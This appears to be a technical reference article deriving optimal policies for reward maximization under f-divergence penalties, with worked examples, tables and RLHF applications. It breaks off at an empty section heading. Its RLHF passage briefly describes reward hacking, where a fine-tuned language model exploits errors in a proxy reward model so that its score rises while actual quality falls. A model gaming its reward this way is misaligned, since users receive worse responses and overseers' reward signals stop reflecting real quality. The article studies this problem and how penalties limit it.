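# Optimal policies when reward is maximized under an f-divergence penalty

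## What is being maximized, and what is an f-divergence?

Divergence-penalized reward maximization is the problem of choosing a probability distribution over a set of options so that the average reward is high while the distribution stays close to a fixed reference distribution. Versions of the problem occur in optimization theory, reinforcement learning and classifier training. In reinforcement learning, the chosen distribution is called the policy, and the fixed one is called the base policy or reference policy. The best-known recent use is fine-tuning large language models, where an option is a whole response to a prompt, the base policy is the model before this stage of training, and the reward is a score for the response.

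An f-divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. Each suitable convex function f defines one, so there are infinitely many. Most work on language models uses just one, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Others lead to different optimal policies, some very different.

### The objective

Write π0(a) for the base probability of option a, r(a) for its reward, and π(a) for its probability under the new policy. The optimal policy is the distribution π that maximizes

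E_π[r] − β D_f(π‖π0) = Σ π(a) r(a) − β D_f(π‖π0),

where the sum runs over all options. The first term is the average reward under π. The second is the penalty: D_f(π‖π0) is zero when π equals π0 and grows as the two move apart, and the positive number β, the penalty strength, sets the exchange rate between divergence and reward. When β is very large the optimal policy is almost the base policy. As β falls towards zero, the optimal policy piles its probability onto the option with the highest reward. Only the ratio of reward to β matters for the choice of π, as Roulet, Liu and colleagues note in *Loss Functions and Operators Generated by f-Divergences* (2025), so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

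We will use a small example throughout. A prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. The base policy gives them probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, their rewards are 0, 1 and 3, and β = 1. The least likely response under the base policy therefore has the highest reward. If the policy stays at the base, the average reward is 0.6 and the penalty is zero. If it always produces C, the average reward is 3, but the penalty, whose size depends on f, may be large.

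For a language model, the same problem arises for each prompt. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) averages the objective over a distribution of prompts. An unrestricted policy can have any distribution for each prompt, independently of the others, so we can maximize the average by solving the problem one prompt at a time. A real network shares its parameters across prompts and may be unable to represent the optimal policy exactly, in which case training can only approximate it.

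Developers train models this way because nobody can write down what makes a response good. *Beyond Reverse KL* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) describes this method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers collect comparisons between pairs of responses, fit a reward model to the comparisons, and then adjust the language model to score well on the reward model while a KL penalty keeps it near its starting point. In practice, they subtract β log(π/π0) from the score of each sampled response, which on average is the same as subtracting the KL penalty.

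The reward model is only a proxy, and the language model can exploit its errors. Wu and colleagues explain that because the comparisons are sparse, the reward model has to extrapolate to responses unlike any it was fitted to. The policy drifts towards such responses where the extrapolated score is high, so the proxy score rises while actual quality falls. Suppose that the reward of 3 for response C is such an error. The harm then depends on how much probability moves to C, which depends on both f and β. Wu and colleagues report that a KL penalty does not reliably prevent the problem, and they point to a 2025 proposal by Huang and colleagues to mix in a chi-squared penalty. A second reason Wang and colleagues looked beyond the usual penalty is that models tuned under it tend to give less varied responses.

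### The divergence and its generator

The f-divergence of π from π0 is

D_f(π‖π0) = Σ π0(a) f(π(a)/π0(a)).

The weight of option a, u = π(a)/π0(a), is the factor by which the new policy multiplies the option's base probability, so a weight of 1 means no change. The function f, called the generator, maps each weight to a number, and the divergence is the average of these numbers under the base policy. The generator must be convex and satisfy f(1) = 0. Because the weights always average to 1 under π0, Jensen's inequality gives Σ π0(a) f(u(a)) ≥ f(1) = 0, so the divergence is never negative. If f is also strictly convex around 1, the divergence is zero only when the two distributions are the same. For the ratio to be defined, π may put probability only on options that the base policy could already produce.

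Suppose a policy gives A, B and C probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, so their weights are 0.5, 1 and 4. With f(u) = u log u (natural logarithms throughout), the values of f are −0.347, 0 and 5.545, and the divergence is 0.6 × (−0.347) + 0 + 0.1 × 5.545 = 0.347. The negative value for A looks odd, since A's probability changed, but it results only from how the generator is written. A different choice of f gives the same divergence without the negative value.

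To see this, add c(u − 1) to f for any constant c. The divergence changes by

Σ π0(a) c (π(a)/π0(a) − 1) = c (Σ π(a) − Σ π0(a)) = c (1 − 1) = 0.

The functions f(u) and f(u) + c(u − 1) generate the same divergence between probability distributions, and many pairs in the literature differ only in this way. Roulet and colleagues generate the chi-squared divergence from (u² − 1)/2, while Belousov and Peters (2019), in *Entropic Regularization of Markov Decision Processes*, use (u − 1)²/2. The first minus the second is u − 1. Likewise, u log u and u log u − u + 1 both give the KL divergence. Their slopes differ by 1, but the normalizing constant in the solution absorbs this difference, so the optimal policy is the same even though two papers may appear to disagree about it.

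This freedom lets us choose c so that f'(1) = 0, where f' is the slope of f. Then f is zero at u = 1 and never negative, so no option contributes a negative amount to the average. In the example, u log u − u + 1 gives values of 0.153 for A, 0 for B and 2.545 for C, and the average is still 0.347.

### Why the scale of f matters

Multiplying f by a constant multiplies the divergence by the same constant, so a penalty with strength β and generator 2f is the same as one with strength 2β and generator f. A value of β is therefore meaningful only relative to the scale of f. Belousov and Peters fix the scale by setting the curvature at the base policy to one, f''(1) = 1. The table gives six common generators under this convention, where it applies, beside a form that often appears in papers and textbooks.

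| Divergence | Generator f(u), scaled | Slope f'(u) | Common unscaled generator | Its curvature at u = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | u log u − u + 1 | log u | u log u | 1 |
| Forward KL | −log u + u − 1 | 1 − 1/u | −log u | 1 |
| Chi-squared (Pearson) | (u − 1)²/2 | u − 1 | (u − 1)² | 2 |
| Squared Hellinger | 2(√u − 1)² | 2 − 2/√u | (√u − 1)²/2 | 1/4 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 2u log u − 2(u + 1) log((u + 1)/2) | 2 log(2u/(u + 1)) | u log u − (u + 1) log((u + 1)/2) | 1/2 |
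| Total variation | no such scaling exists | −1/2 below u = 1, +1/2 above | half the absolute value of u − 1 | undefined |

The scaling makes β comparable across smooth divergences only for small departures from the base policy. For weights u near 1, any smooth generator with f(1) = 0, f'(1) = 0 and f''(1) = 1 is approximately (u − 1)²/2, the chi-squared generator, so the penalties are equal to leading order. Belousov and Peters conclude that the choice of f matters little when the penalty is strong, since a strong penalty keeps every weight close to 1. For large departures the penalties differ, as some trial policies for the three responses show.

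| Probabilities of A, B, C | Average reward | Reverse KL | Forward KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 (the base policy) | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.58, 0.31, 0.11 | 0.64 | 0.00099 | 0.00097 | 0.00100 |
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 1.50 | 0.347 | 0.277 | 0.525 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 3.00 | 2.303 | infinite | 4.500 |

The three penalties for the small step are within 3 percent of one another. In the third row, the chi-squared penalty is nearly twice the forward KL penalty. In the last row, forward KL is infinite, while reverse KL is still below the reward. With β = 1, the third policy does better than both the base policy and the move to C under all three penalties, so neither extreme is optimal.

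Comparisons like these are misleading without a common scale. Wang and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both list the chi-squared generator as (u − 1)², twice the scaled one. Under that definition, the third policy's penalty is 1.05, and with β = 1 its objective is 1.50 − 1.05 = 0.45, worse than staying at the base policy. Under the scaled definition, its objective is 0.975, a clear improvement over the base. The results differ only because the two definitions of chi-squared differ by a factor of two. The mixed penalty that Wu and colleagues list, u log u + (u − 1)², has curvature 3 at the base policy, so comparing it with reverse KL at equal β changes both the shape of the penalty and its strength, which is three times as great for small steps.

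Even specialists can lose track of such factors. For example, a table in *Beyond Softmax and Entropy* (Labbi, Tiapkin and colleagues, 2026) pairs the unscaled Jensen–Shannon generator with the optimal policy for half that generator.

Total variation does not fit this scheme because its generator has a kink at u = 1, so there is no slope there to set to zero and no curvature to set to one. For a small step, total variation is proportional to the size of the step rather than its square. The step to 0.58, 0.31 and 0.11 therefore gives a value of 0.02, about twenty times as much as under the smooth divergences. Away from the kink, the generator's slope takes only two values, so f' has no ordinary inverse, which is an obstacle for a solution that depends on inverting it.

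The notation for the penalty strength also varies. Belousov and Peters write η for β, whereas Wu and colleagues write η for 1/β, so a large η means a strong penalty in the first paper and a weak one in the second.

### Two meanings of "reverse KL"

The KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments. The version that RLHF ordinarily uses is

D_KL(π‖π0) = Σ π(a) log(π(a)/π0(a)),

with the new policy first. Wang and colleagues call this reverse KL, as does most of the language-model literature, and they call D_KL(π0‖π) forward KL. A way to keep them apart is that forward KL averages over the fixed base policy and reverse KL over the policy in training.

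Belousov and Peters (2018), in *f-Divergence constrained policy improvement*, swap the names used in the language-model literature. They call D_KL(π‖π0) the KL divergence and D_KL(π0‖π) the "reverse KL". Roulet and colleagues do the same. A reader who misses this difference will attribute each penalty's properties to the other. From here on, this report uses the language-model names, even when the cited authors don't.

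Every f-divergence has such a mirror image. Roulet and colleagues construct it by setting g(u) = u f(1/u), which gives D_g(π‖π0) = D_f(π0‖π). Applying this to u log u − u + 1 gives the expected −log u + u − 1. Applying it to the chi-squared generator gives (u − 1)²/(2u), which generates the Neyman chi-squared divergence. This behaves quite differently from the Pearson version in the table. Squared Hellinger, Jensen–Shannon and total variation are their own mirror images, so swapping π and π0 doesn't change their values.

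### Where the idea comes from

Statisticians and information theorists introduced f-divergences in the 1960s to measure differences between distributions. They have been used as penalties in optimization since at least Teboulle's *Entropic Proximal Mappings with Applications to Nonlinear Programming* (1992). Moreau's proximal mapping minimizes a function plus the squared distance from a given point, which keeps the result near that point. Teboulle replaced the squared distance with an f-divergence (he wrote φ for f) and showed that the resulting mappings share properties with Moreau's. A follow-up, *Entropy-like proximal methods in convex programming* (1994), analysed the convergence of an algorithm that applies such mappings repeatedly.

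Belousov and Peters applied the idea to reinforcement learning, and believed they were the first to study policy improvement this way. Several established algorithms already limited the KL divergence between successive policies, to prevent large changes based on limited data. Belousov and Peters replaced KL with a general f-divergence and began with the simplest case, a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several actions and there is no state. The objective for a single update is the one above, but their base policy is the agent's current policy, so it changes after every update, while in RLHF it normally stays fixed. They also note that the divergence can be capped instead of penalized. The optimization then determines β as the Lagrange multiplier for the cap, and the rest of the analysis still applies.

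In 2023, Wang and colleagues introduced general f-divergences to preference training, where a language model learns directly from comparisons without a separate reward model. They keep the reward and use the divergence only as a penalty for leaving the base policy. Go and colleagues addressed a different problem that year: they had the user specify a target distribution and minimized an f-divergence to it.

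Later work uses the same maximization under other names. Roulet and colleagues call its solution the f-softargmax and use it to turn a classifier's raw scores into probabilities, with prior class weights in place of the base policy. Labbi and colleagues use the f-softargmax to define a reinforcement learner's policies, and pair it with a penalty built from the same f. Wu and colleagues study how fast an RLHF learner that gathers preference comparisons as it learns can approach the optimal policy. For divergences whose derivative f' is invertible and unbounded below at u = 0, they prove that the learner's total shortfall grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds.

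## How is the optimal policy derived?

Lagrange multipliers are a standard method for maximizing a function under constraints. The form of the optimal policy follows from the extension of this method to inequality constraints, the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions. Belousov and Peters used this approach to derive policy updates for bandit problems, and Wang and colleagues and Wu and colleagues give much the same argument for language models. We assume that there are finitely many options and that each has a positive base probability. A language model with a cap on response length meets the first assumption because its vocabulary is finite. We leave out any option to which the base policy gives zero probability.

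### From the Lagrangian to the weights

For a single prompt, we maximize the average reward minus the penalty, subject to Σ π(a) = 1 and π(a) ≥ 0 for every option. We attach a multiplier λ to the requirement that the probabilities sum to one, and a multiplier κ(a) ≥ 0 to each non-negativity requirement. The Lagrangian is

L = Σ π(a) r(a) − β Σ π0(a) f(π(a)/π0(a)) − λ(Σ π(a) − 1) + Σ κ(a) π(a).

Now differentiate with respect to π(a). The reward term contributes r(a). In the penalty term, the chain rule produces a factor 1/π0(a), which cancels the π0(a) in front and leaves β f'(u(a)), where u(a) = π(a)/π0(a) is the option's weight. Setting the derivative to zero gives the stationarity condition:

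r(a) − β f'(u(a)) − λ + κ(a) = 0.

The base probability now appears only inside the weight, so two options with the same reward get the same weight, even if one was a thousand times more likely under the base policy.

The remaining condition is complementary slackness, κ(a) π(a) = 0, so either an option has positive probability and κ(a) = 0, or it has zero probability and κ(a) can be positive.

If π(a) > 0, then κ(a) = 0 and f'(u(a)) = (r(a) − λ)/β. A strictly convex f has a strictly increasing slope, so we can invert f' and get u(a) = (f')⁻¹((r(a) − λ)/β).

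If π(a) = 0, the stationarity condition gives κ(a) = λ + β f'(0) − r(a). Since κ(a) cannot be negative, an option gets zero probability only if its reward satisfies r(a) ≤ λ + β f'(0).

Let ψ(s) be the inverse of f' at s, or zero if s is at or below the smallest slope of f. Both cases then fit into one formula:

π(a) = π0(a) ψ((r(a) − λ)/β).

The constant λ is the same for every option, and its value makes the probabilities sum to one. Finding that value means solving a separate equation in one unknown.

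Belousov and Peters write the same solution with the convex conjugate f*, where f*(s) is the largest value of su − f(u) over u ≥ 0. Once λ is fixed, each option's weight depends only on its own reward. The weight is the u that maximizes su − f(u) with s = (r(a) − λ)/β, which is the derivative of f* at s. So ψ is the derivative of f*, and it clips weights at zero because u cannot be negative.

The formula also appears in robust optimization, where an adversary reweights scenarios to maximize the expected cost while keeping the divergence from a nominal distribution at most ε. In *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025), the adversary multiplies each scenario's probability by the inverse of f' at δ(cost + c), where δ corresponds to 1/β and c to −λ. Because the divergence is capped instead of penalized, δ is also unknown. For a small cap, the paper's approximation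 for δ gives β ≈ √(Var(r)/(2ε)), where Var(r) is the variance of the reward under the base policy and f is scaled so that f''(1) = 1. For the three responses A, B and C, the variance is 0.84, so a cap of 0.01 corresponds to a β of about 6.5 for any smooth divergence scaled this way.

### Why these conditions are enough

Setting the derivative to zero finds a maximum, rather than a minimum or a saddle point, because the objective is concave in π. Average reward is linear in π, and the penalty subtracted from it is convex.

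To see why concavity settles the matter, write J for the objective, suppose that π satisfies all the conditions, and let π' be any other distribution, with weights v(a). A convex function never falls below its tangents, so f(v) ≥ f(u) + f'(u)(v − u). Applying this to every option gives

J(π') − J(π) ≤ Σ π0(a) (v(a) − u(a)) (r(a) − β f'(u(a))).

The last bracket equals λ − κ(a) by the stationarity condition. The λ part of the sum is zero because π and π' sum to one. The κ part is Σ κ(a) π(a) − Σ κ(a) π'(a). The first sum is zero by complementary slackness, and the second is non-negative because κ(a) and π'(a) are non-negative, so the κ part is at most zero. Hence J(π') ≤ J(π), so π is optimal.

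If f is strictly convex, the tangent inequality is strict wherever v(a) differs from u(a). Every other distribution then does strictly worse, so the optimum is unique.

### Every option in use has the same net reward

For an option with positive probability, the stationarity condition rearranges to

r(a) − β f'(u(a)) = λ.

The term β f'(u(a)) is the marginal penalty, the rate at which the penalty changes as option a gains probability. At the optimum, reward minus marginal penalty is the same for every option with positive probability, and λ is this common value. If two of these options had different values, moving a little probability from the lower to the higher would improve the objective.

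The table illustrates this for the three responses, using β = 1 and the chi-squared penalty, whose slope is u − 1. It compares the earlier trial policy, which has probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, with the optimal policy, which has probabilities 0.24, 0.42 and 0.34.

| Response | Reward | Weight, trial policy | Net reward, trial policy | Weight, optimal policy | Net reward, optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
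| A | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 0 | 3.4 | 0.6 |

Under the trial policy, C has the highest reward but the lowest net reward, because its probability is already four times the base value. Moving 0.01 of probability from C to B raises the objective from 0.975 to 0.984. At the optimum, the objective is 1.02, and no shift of probability can raise it further.

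If we halve β to 0.5, the optimal probabilities of responses A, B and C become 0, 0.45 and 0.55. B and C both have a net reward of 0.75. At a probability of zero, A's marginal penalty is 0.5 × (−1) = −0.5, so its net reward is 0.5. This is 0.25 below the net reward of B and C, and κ(A) equals that gap. In general, the multiplier κ(a) measures how far an unused response's net reward falls below the level at which it would be worth using.

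When f is scaled so that f'(1) = 0, λ is also the reward at which an option keeps its base probability. Options with higher rewards gain probability, and options with lower rewards lose it. Belousov and Peters liken λ to the baseline in policy-gradient methods, a reference level that the learner subtracts from each reward before deciding which actions to make more likely. This interpretation depends on the scaling. With u log u as the generator for reverse KL, λ is lower than that reward by β.

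### The general theorem and the two boundary slopes

Wang et al. and Wu et al. both require f' to be invertible and undefined at zero. Every option then has positive probability, so every κ(a) is zero. This requirement excludes the chi-squared divergence, but Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, prove a version of the result that includes it.

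Their theorem requires f to be strictly convex, with f(1) = 0 and a continuous slope for u > 0. The value f(0), which may be infinite, must be the limit of f(u) as u falls to zero. Two numbers then describe the behaviour of f at the extremes:

ℓ = the limit of f'(u) as u → 0, and h = the limit of f'(u) as u → ∞.

The weight function is ψ(s) = (f')⁻¹(s) for s between ℓ and h, and ψ(s) = 0 for s ≤ ℓ if ℓ is finite. If the base policy gives every option positive probability, the unique optimal policy is π(a) = π0(a) ψ((r(a) − λ)/β), where λ is the only value that makes the probabilities sum to one. If h is finite, then λ > r_max − βh, where r_max is the highest reward.

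Latham and Moharrami first show that an optimum exists. This follows because the probability distributions over finitely many options form a closed and bounded set, and the objective does not suddenly drop at the edge of this set and is finite at the base policy. They then apply the conditions above to each option separately.

The table gives both slopes for the scaled generators. It also includes the triangular discrimination, generated by (u − 1)²/(u + 1), for which both slopes are finite.

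| Divergence | Slope as u → 0 (ℓ) | Slope as u → ∞ (h) | Which options get zero probability? | Lower bound on λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | −∞ | ∞ | none | none |
| Forward KL | −∞ | 1 | none | r_max − β |
| Squared Hellinger | −∞ | 2 | none | r_max − 2β |
| Jensen–Shannon | −∞ | 2 log 2 ≈ 1.386 | none | r_max − 1.386β |
| Chi-squared | −1 | ∞ | those with r ≤ λ − β | none |
| Triangular discrimination | −3 | 1 | those with r ≤ λ − 3β | r_max − β |

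Whether clipping can happen depends on the slope of f at zero rather than its value there, as Belousov and Peters point out. Under reverse KL, the penalty stays finite even when a policy drops an option altogether. For example, a policy that always produces response C has a penalty of 2.303. Yet this policy is never optimal, however small β is, because the slope at zero is infinite. Moving a small enough amount of probability to an unused option therefore always reduces the weighted penalty by more than it reduces the average reward. With β = 1, moving a thousandth of the probability from C to A, the worst response, lowers the average reward by 0.003 but lowers the penalty by 0.0097. Under chi-squared, the reduction in penalty per unit of probability moved is limited, so a sufficiently bad option can stay at zero.

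The mix of reverse KL and chi-squared that Wu and colleagues list also has an infinite slope at zero. Its slope is log u + 2u − 1, and log u falls without limit as u approaches zero. Adding any amount of reverse KL to a chi-squared penalty therefore gives every response a positive probability, though it may be minute.

The lower bound on λ comes from h, the slope of f at infinity. If h is finite, an option's marginal penalty stays below βh at every weight. If λ were at or below r_max − βh, the best option's net reward would therefore exceed λ at every weight, and no weight could satisfy the stationarity condition. The same limit applies to the convex conjugate, because when s is greater than h, su − f(u) grows without bound as u grows, and f*(s) is infinite. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) states the general result that the conjugate of an f-divergence's function f is finite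 only up to the slope of f at infinity, with no upper limit if that slope is infinite.

Clipping can also complicate methods that build on the formula. Latham and Moharrami want to maximize the reward of one population while guaranteeing a minimum average reward for a protected group. They add the group's reward, times a multiplier, to the population's reward, apply the theorem to the sum, and search for the right multiplier. Under reverse KL, changing the multiplier always changes the policy, as long as the group's reward varies between responses. Under a penalty that clips, the policy may put all its probability on one response for each prompt, and small changes in the multiplier then have no effect. Latham and Moharrami therefore warn that the function the search minimizes, which they show is strongly convex under reverse KL, is not necessarily strongly convex under a penalty that clips.

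### Adding a constant to every reward

If we add a constant c to the reward of every response to a prompt, every policy's average reward rises by c, because probabilities sum to one. The penalty does not change, so the optimal policy stays the same. In the formula, λ also rises by c, so r(a) − λ is unchanged. The constant can differ from one prompt to another. Wu and colleagues prove this invariance under their conditions on f, but the argument from averages holds for every f-divergence.

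RLHF relies on this property because developers cannot determine the constant from human comparisons. They usually fit rewards with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer one response to another depends only on the difference between the two rewards. So two reward models that differ only by a constant for each prompt predict the same preferences, and they lead to the same optimal policy.

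The property fails when a problem depends on the absolute level of a reward. In the problem that Latham and Moharrami study, adding a constant to the protected group's rewards leaves all predicted preferences unchanged but makes the required minimum easier to reach. They note that constraining the group's improvement over the base policy would avoid this but would give a different guarantee.

### A misplaced normalizer

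There is a tempting shortcut in the derivation. We could ignore λ, set each weight to (f')⁻¹(r(a)/β), and divide all the weights by their average Z so that the probabilities sum to one. This gives

π(a) = (1/Z) π0(a) (f')⁻¹(r(a)/β).

Wang and colleagues first give this formula as the solution, then rewrite it with λ inside the inverse. The two formulas are not equivalent, and the one with Z is wrong in general.

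A small counterexample shows this. Take two options with base probability 1/2 each, rewards of 1 and 0, β = 1 and the scaled chi-squared penalty, for which the inverse of f' is 1 + s. The correct solution has λ = 0.5, weights of 1.5 and 0.5, and probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. Its objective is 0.75 − 0.125 = 0.625. The shortcut gives unnormalized weights of 2 and 1, with average Z = 1.5, so its probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3. Its objective is lower, at 0.667 − 0.056 = 0.611. The two options would have equal net rewards at the optimum, but under the shortcut the better option has 2/3 and the other has 1/3.

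The stationarity condition subtracts the same amount, λ/β, from every option's slope f'(u), whereas dividing by Z scales every weight by the same factor. These operations are equivalent for reverse KL because f' is a logarithm, so subtracting λ/β from the slope divides the weight by exp(λ/β), as in exp((r − λ)/β) = exp(r/β) × exp(−λ/β).

For other divergences, adding a constant to every reward changes the shortcut's answer, although it doesn't change the optimal policy. In the counterexample, the correct probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25 whatever constant we add to both rewards. The shortcut gives the better option a probability of 1 when the rewards are 0 and −1, but only 0.502 when they are 101 and 100. It is correct only if the rewards make λ zero, as 0.5 and −0.5 do. For the shortcut to be correct for all rewards, adding a constant to the rewards must multiply all the weights by the same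 factor, and exponentials are the only continuous weight functions with this property. Among the divergences the theorem covers, the shortcut therefore always works only for reverse KL and rescaled versions of it.

Under forward KL, applying the inverse slope directly to the rewards and then normalizing can favor the worse option. The common generator −log u has slope −1/u, whose inverse, −1/s, is valid only for negative s. If two options have rewards of 2 and 1, equal base probabilities, and β = 1, using the inverse anyway gives weights of −1/2 and −1. Dividing these by their average, −3/4, gives 2/3 and 4/3, which look valid because they are positive and average to 1. But the resulting policy gives the better option a probability of 1/3 and the worse one 2/3.

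The slip does not affect Wang and colleagues' main results. They found that with Z the relationship between reward and policy was too complicated to use for most divergences, so they based their theorem and training method on the version with λ.

### Total variation, where the slope has no inverse

The generator of total variation is not strictly convex, so the theorem does not cover it. We can still find the optimal policy by a direct argument.

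Moving an amount p of probability from option a to the best option raises the total variation by p, since a's loss and the best option's gain each contribute p/2. This adds βp to the penalty and raises the average reward by p(r_max − r(a)), so the move is worthwhile if r(a) is more than β below r_max. Under total variation, the marginal penalty is always β, so if moving some of an option's probability is worthwhile, so is moving all of it. Under a smooth penalty, the marginal penalty rises as more probability moves, so the optimal policy usually stops partway.

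The optimal policy therefore moves all the probability from every option whose reward is more than β below the highest to the option with the highest reward. Every other option keeps its base probability. The optimum is not unique if an option's reward is exactly β below the highest, because moving any share of its probability to the best option leaves the objective unchanged. It is also not unique if several options tie for best, because they can divide the added probability in any way.

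The stationarity condition gives the same answer if we let the slope at the kink take any value between −1/2 and +1/2. An option keeps a weight of 1 if (r(a) − λ)/β lies inside that range. Only options at the upper end can gain probability, so if any probability moves, λ = r_max − β/2. Options with rewards more than β below r_max are then below the lower end and get zero probability.

For the three responses, with rewards of 0, 1 and 3, the policy changes in jumps:

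| Penalty strength | Probabilities of A, B, C |
|---|---|
| β below 2 | 0, 0, 1 |
| β between 2 and 3 | 0, 0.3, 0.7 |
| β above 3 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 (the base policy) |

A policy trained under this penalty stays identical to the base policy whenever all the rewards lie within β of one another. Under the penalties that the theorem covers, that happens only if all the rewards are equal. But if the reward model is wrong to give C a reward of 3, a β slightly below 3 moves 60 percent of the probability onto C.

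The version with a cap on the distance is older. Charalambous, Tzortzis and colleagues (2013), in *Extremum Problems with Total Variation Distance and their Applications*, maximize the average payoff within a given total variation distance of a nominal distribution. Their distance is twice as large as the one here, so a cap of R lets at most R/2 of the probability move. Their solution moves probability from the options with the lowest payoff to those with the highest. If the lowest-payoff options have at least R/2 of the probability, the average payoff rises by R/2 times the gap between the highest and lowest payoffs. Otherwise, the solution also takes probability from the next-lowest options, a process that *Dynamic Programming Subject to Total Variation Distance Ambiguity* (2014) describes as water-filling. Charalambous and colleagues also point out that total variation, unlike KL, still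 makes sense for options with zero probability under the nominal distribution. If we allowed such options, a total variation penalty could move the policy onto a response that the base policy never produces.

For total variation, the cap gives finer control than the penalty. If at most 0.7 of the probability can move, all of A's 0.6 and 0.1 of B's probability move to C, leaving A, B and C with probabilities of 0, 0.2 and 0.8. Under the penalty, this policy is optimal only when β is exactly 2, where every other way of dividing B's original probability between B and C is equally good.

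## How is the normalizing constant found, and when does a solution exist?

The formula π(a) = π0(a) ψ((r(a) − λ)/β) leaves one number to find for each prompt. The probabilities sum to one exactly when the weights average to one under the base policy, so λ must satisfy

E_π0[ψ((r − λ)/β)] = 1.

Raising λ lowers every weight that is not already zero, so the average weight falls. Latham and Moharrami use this to prove that the solution is unique. With finitely many options, the average weight falls continuously from infinity at the lower end of λ's range towards zero, so it equals 1 at exactly one value of λ.

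### Bisection

Under the scaling f'(1) = 0, an option with reward λ has a weight of 1. The weights must average 1, so λ lies between the lowest reward r_min and the highest reward r_max. If λ were above r_max, every weight would be below 1, and if it were below r_min, every weight would be above 1. When the slope of f has a finite limit h at infinity, λ must also exceed r_max − βh, as we saw above.

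These bounds give a starting interval. Its lower end is the larger of r_min and r_max − βh, and its upper end is r_max. Then repeat three steps:

1. Take the midpoint of the interval as a trial value of λ.
2. Compute the average weight at that value.
3. If the average is above 1, move the lower end of the interval to the midpoint. Otherwise, move the upper end there.

Each round halves the interval, so twenty rounds shrink it about a millionfold.

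Take forward KL with β = 1 and the responses A, B and C, which have base probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rewards 0, 1 and 3. Here ψ(s) = 1/(1 − s) and h = 1, so the equation is

0.6/(1 + λ) + 0.3/λ + 0.1/(λ − 2) = 1,

and λ lies between 2 and 3. The average weight is 0.491 at 2.5, 0.718 at 2.25 and 1.133 at 2.125, so the solution is between 2.125 and 2.25. Further rounds give 2.149. Newton's method is usually faster but needs more care here, because the average weight rises so steeply near λ = 2. Starting from 2.5, its first step lands at 1.48, outside the range where the weights make sense.

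For two penalties, λ can be found without a numerical search. Under reverse KL, exp(−λ/β) is a common factor of all the weights, so λ = β log E_π0[exp(r/β)]. Under chi-squared, the weights 1 + (r − λ)/β average to one when λ is the mean reward under π0, and this is the solution if none of the weights is negative. Otherwise, clipping the negative weights to zero changes the equation for λ, and a method based on sorting the rewards solves it exactly.

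### The dual problem

There is a second way to find λ, which also gives the best attainable value of the objective. Take any policy, with weights u(a), and any number λ. The weights average to one, so we can add λ and subtract λ times their average without changing anything:

E_π[r] − β D_f(π‖π0) = λ + E_π0[u(r − λ) − β f(u)].

By the definition of the convex conjugate f*, the expression inside the last average is at most β f*((r − λ)/β) for each option. Therefore

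E_π[r] − β D_f(π‖π0) ≤ λ + β E_π0[f*((r − λ)/β)].

The right side doesn't depend on the policy, so each value of λ gives a ceiling on what any policy can achieve. The two sides are equal when every weight is ψ((r − λ)/β), and those weights form a genuine policy when they average to one. So the highest value of the objective equals the lowest ceiling:

max over π of E_π[r] − β D_f(π‖π0) = min over λ of λ + β E_π0[f*((r − λ)/β)].

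The dual problem is to minimize this upper bound over λ. The bound's derivative with respect to λ is one minus the average weight, so minimizing the bound is equivalent to solving the normalization equation. Belousov and Peters state the dual with the multipliers κ(a) as extra unknowns. Defining f* over non-negative u includes the clipping in f*, so λ is the only unknown.

Even before we have the exact solution, we can use an upper bound on the objective to limit how far a trial policy is from optimal. The trial policy with probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 has an objective of 0.975 under the chi-squared penalty, and the upper bound at λ = 0.6 is 1.02, so no policy can beat the trial policy by more than 0.045.

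For reverse KL, f*(s) = exp(s) − 1, and the minimum is β log E_π0[exp(r/β)]. The formula for λ is the same, so the normalizing constant equals the best value of the objective, which is 1.231 in the example.

For chi-squared, f*(s) = s + s²/2 when s ≥ −1, and −1/2 below that. If no option falls on the lower branch, the minimum is the mean reward plus Var(r)/(2β), both computed under the base policy. In the example, this gives 0.6 + 0.84/2 = 1.02. *General risk measures for robust machine learning* (2019) tabulates both branches for a generator twice as large. Leaving out the flat branch overstates the optimum once clipping begins. With β = 0.5, the true optimum is 1.425, but the quadratic branch alone gives 1.44 because it assigns response A an invalid weight of −0.2.

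### Is λ above or below the average base reward?

The α-divergences are a one-parameter family with slope f'(u) = (u^(α−1) − 1)/(α − 1). They include forward KL at α = 0, reverse KL as the limit at α = 1, and chi-squared at α = 2. The three responses have an average base reward of 0.6. With β = 1, the solutions are as follows.

| α | Penalty | λ | Best value of the objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Forward KL | 2.149 | 1.422 |
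| 1 | Reverse KL | 1.231 | 1.231 |
| 1.5 | – | 0.822 | 1.103 |
| 2 | Chi-squared | 0.600 | 1.020 |
| 3 | – | 0.375 | 0.925 |

Jensen's inequality explains why λ crosses the average base reward at α = 2. Let s = (r − λ)/β. Then the average of ψ(s) is 1, which equals ψ(0). If ψ is convex, ψ at the average of s is at most 1, so the average of s is at most zero and λ is at least the average base reward. If ψ is concave, λ is at most the average base reward. Without clipping, ψ(s) = (1 + (α − 1)s)^(1/(α − 1)), which is convex for α below 2, linear at 2 and concave above 2.

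In their preprint, Belousov and Peters put the change at α = 1, with λ above the average for smaller α and at or below it for larger α. The rows for α = 1 and α = 1.5 contradict this. So does the preprint's result that λ approaches the highest reward as β falls to zero, whatever the divergence. For example, with α = 3 and β = 0.04, clipping removes A and B, so the policy always produces C, and λ is 1.02, above the average of 0.6.

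The table also shows that the meaning of λ depends on the divergence. Averaging the net-reward equation under the optimal policy gives λ = E_π[r] − β E_π[f'(u)]. Under forward KL, E_π[f'(u)] is zero, so λ is the average reward of the optimal policy, here 2.149.

### Very strong and very weak penalties

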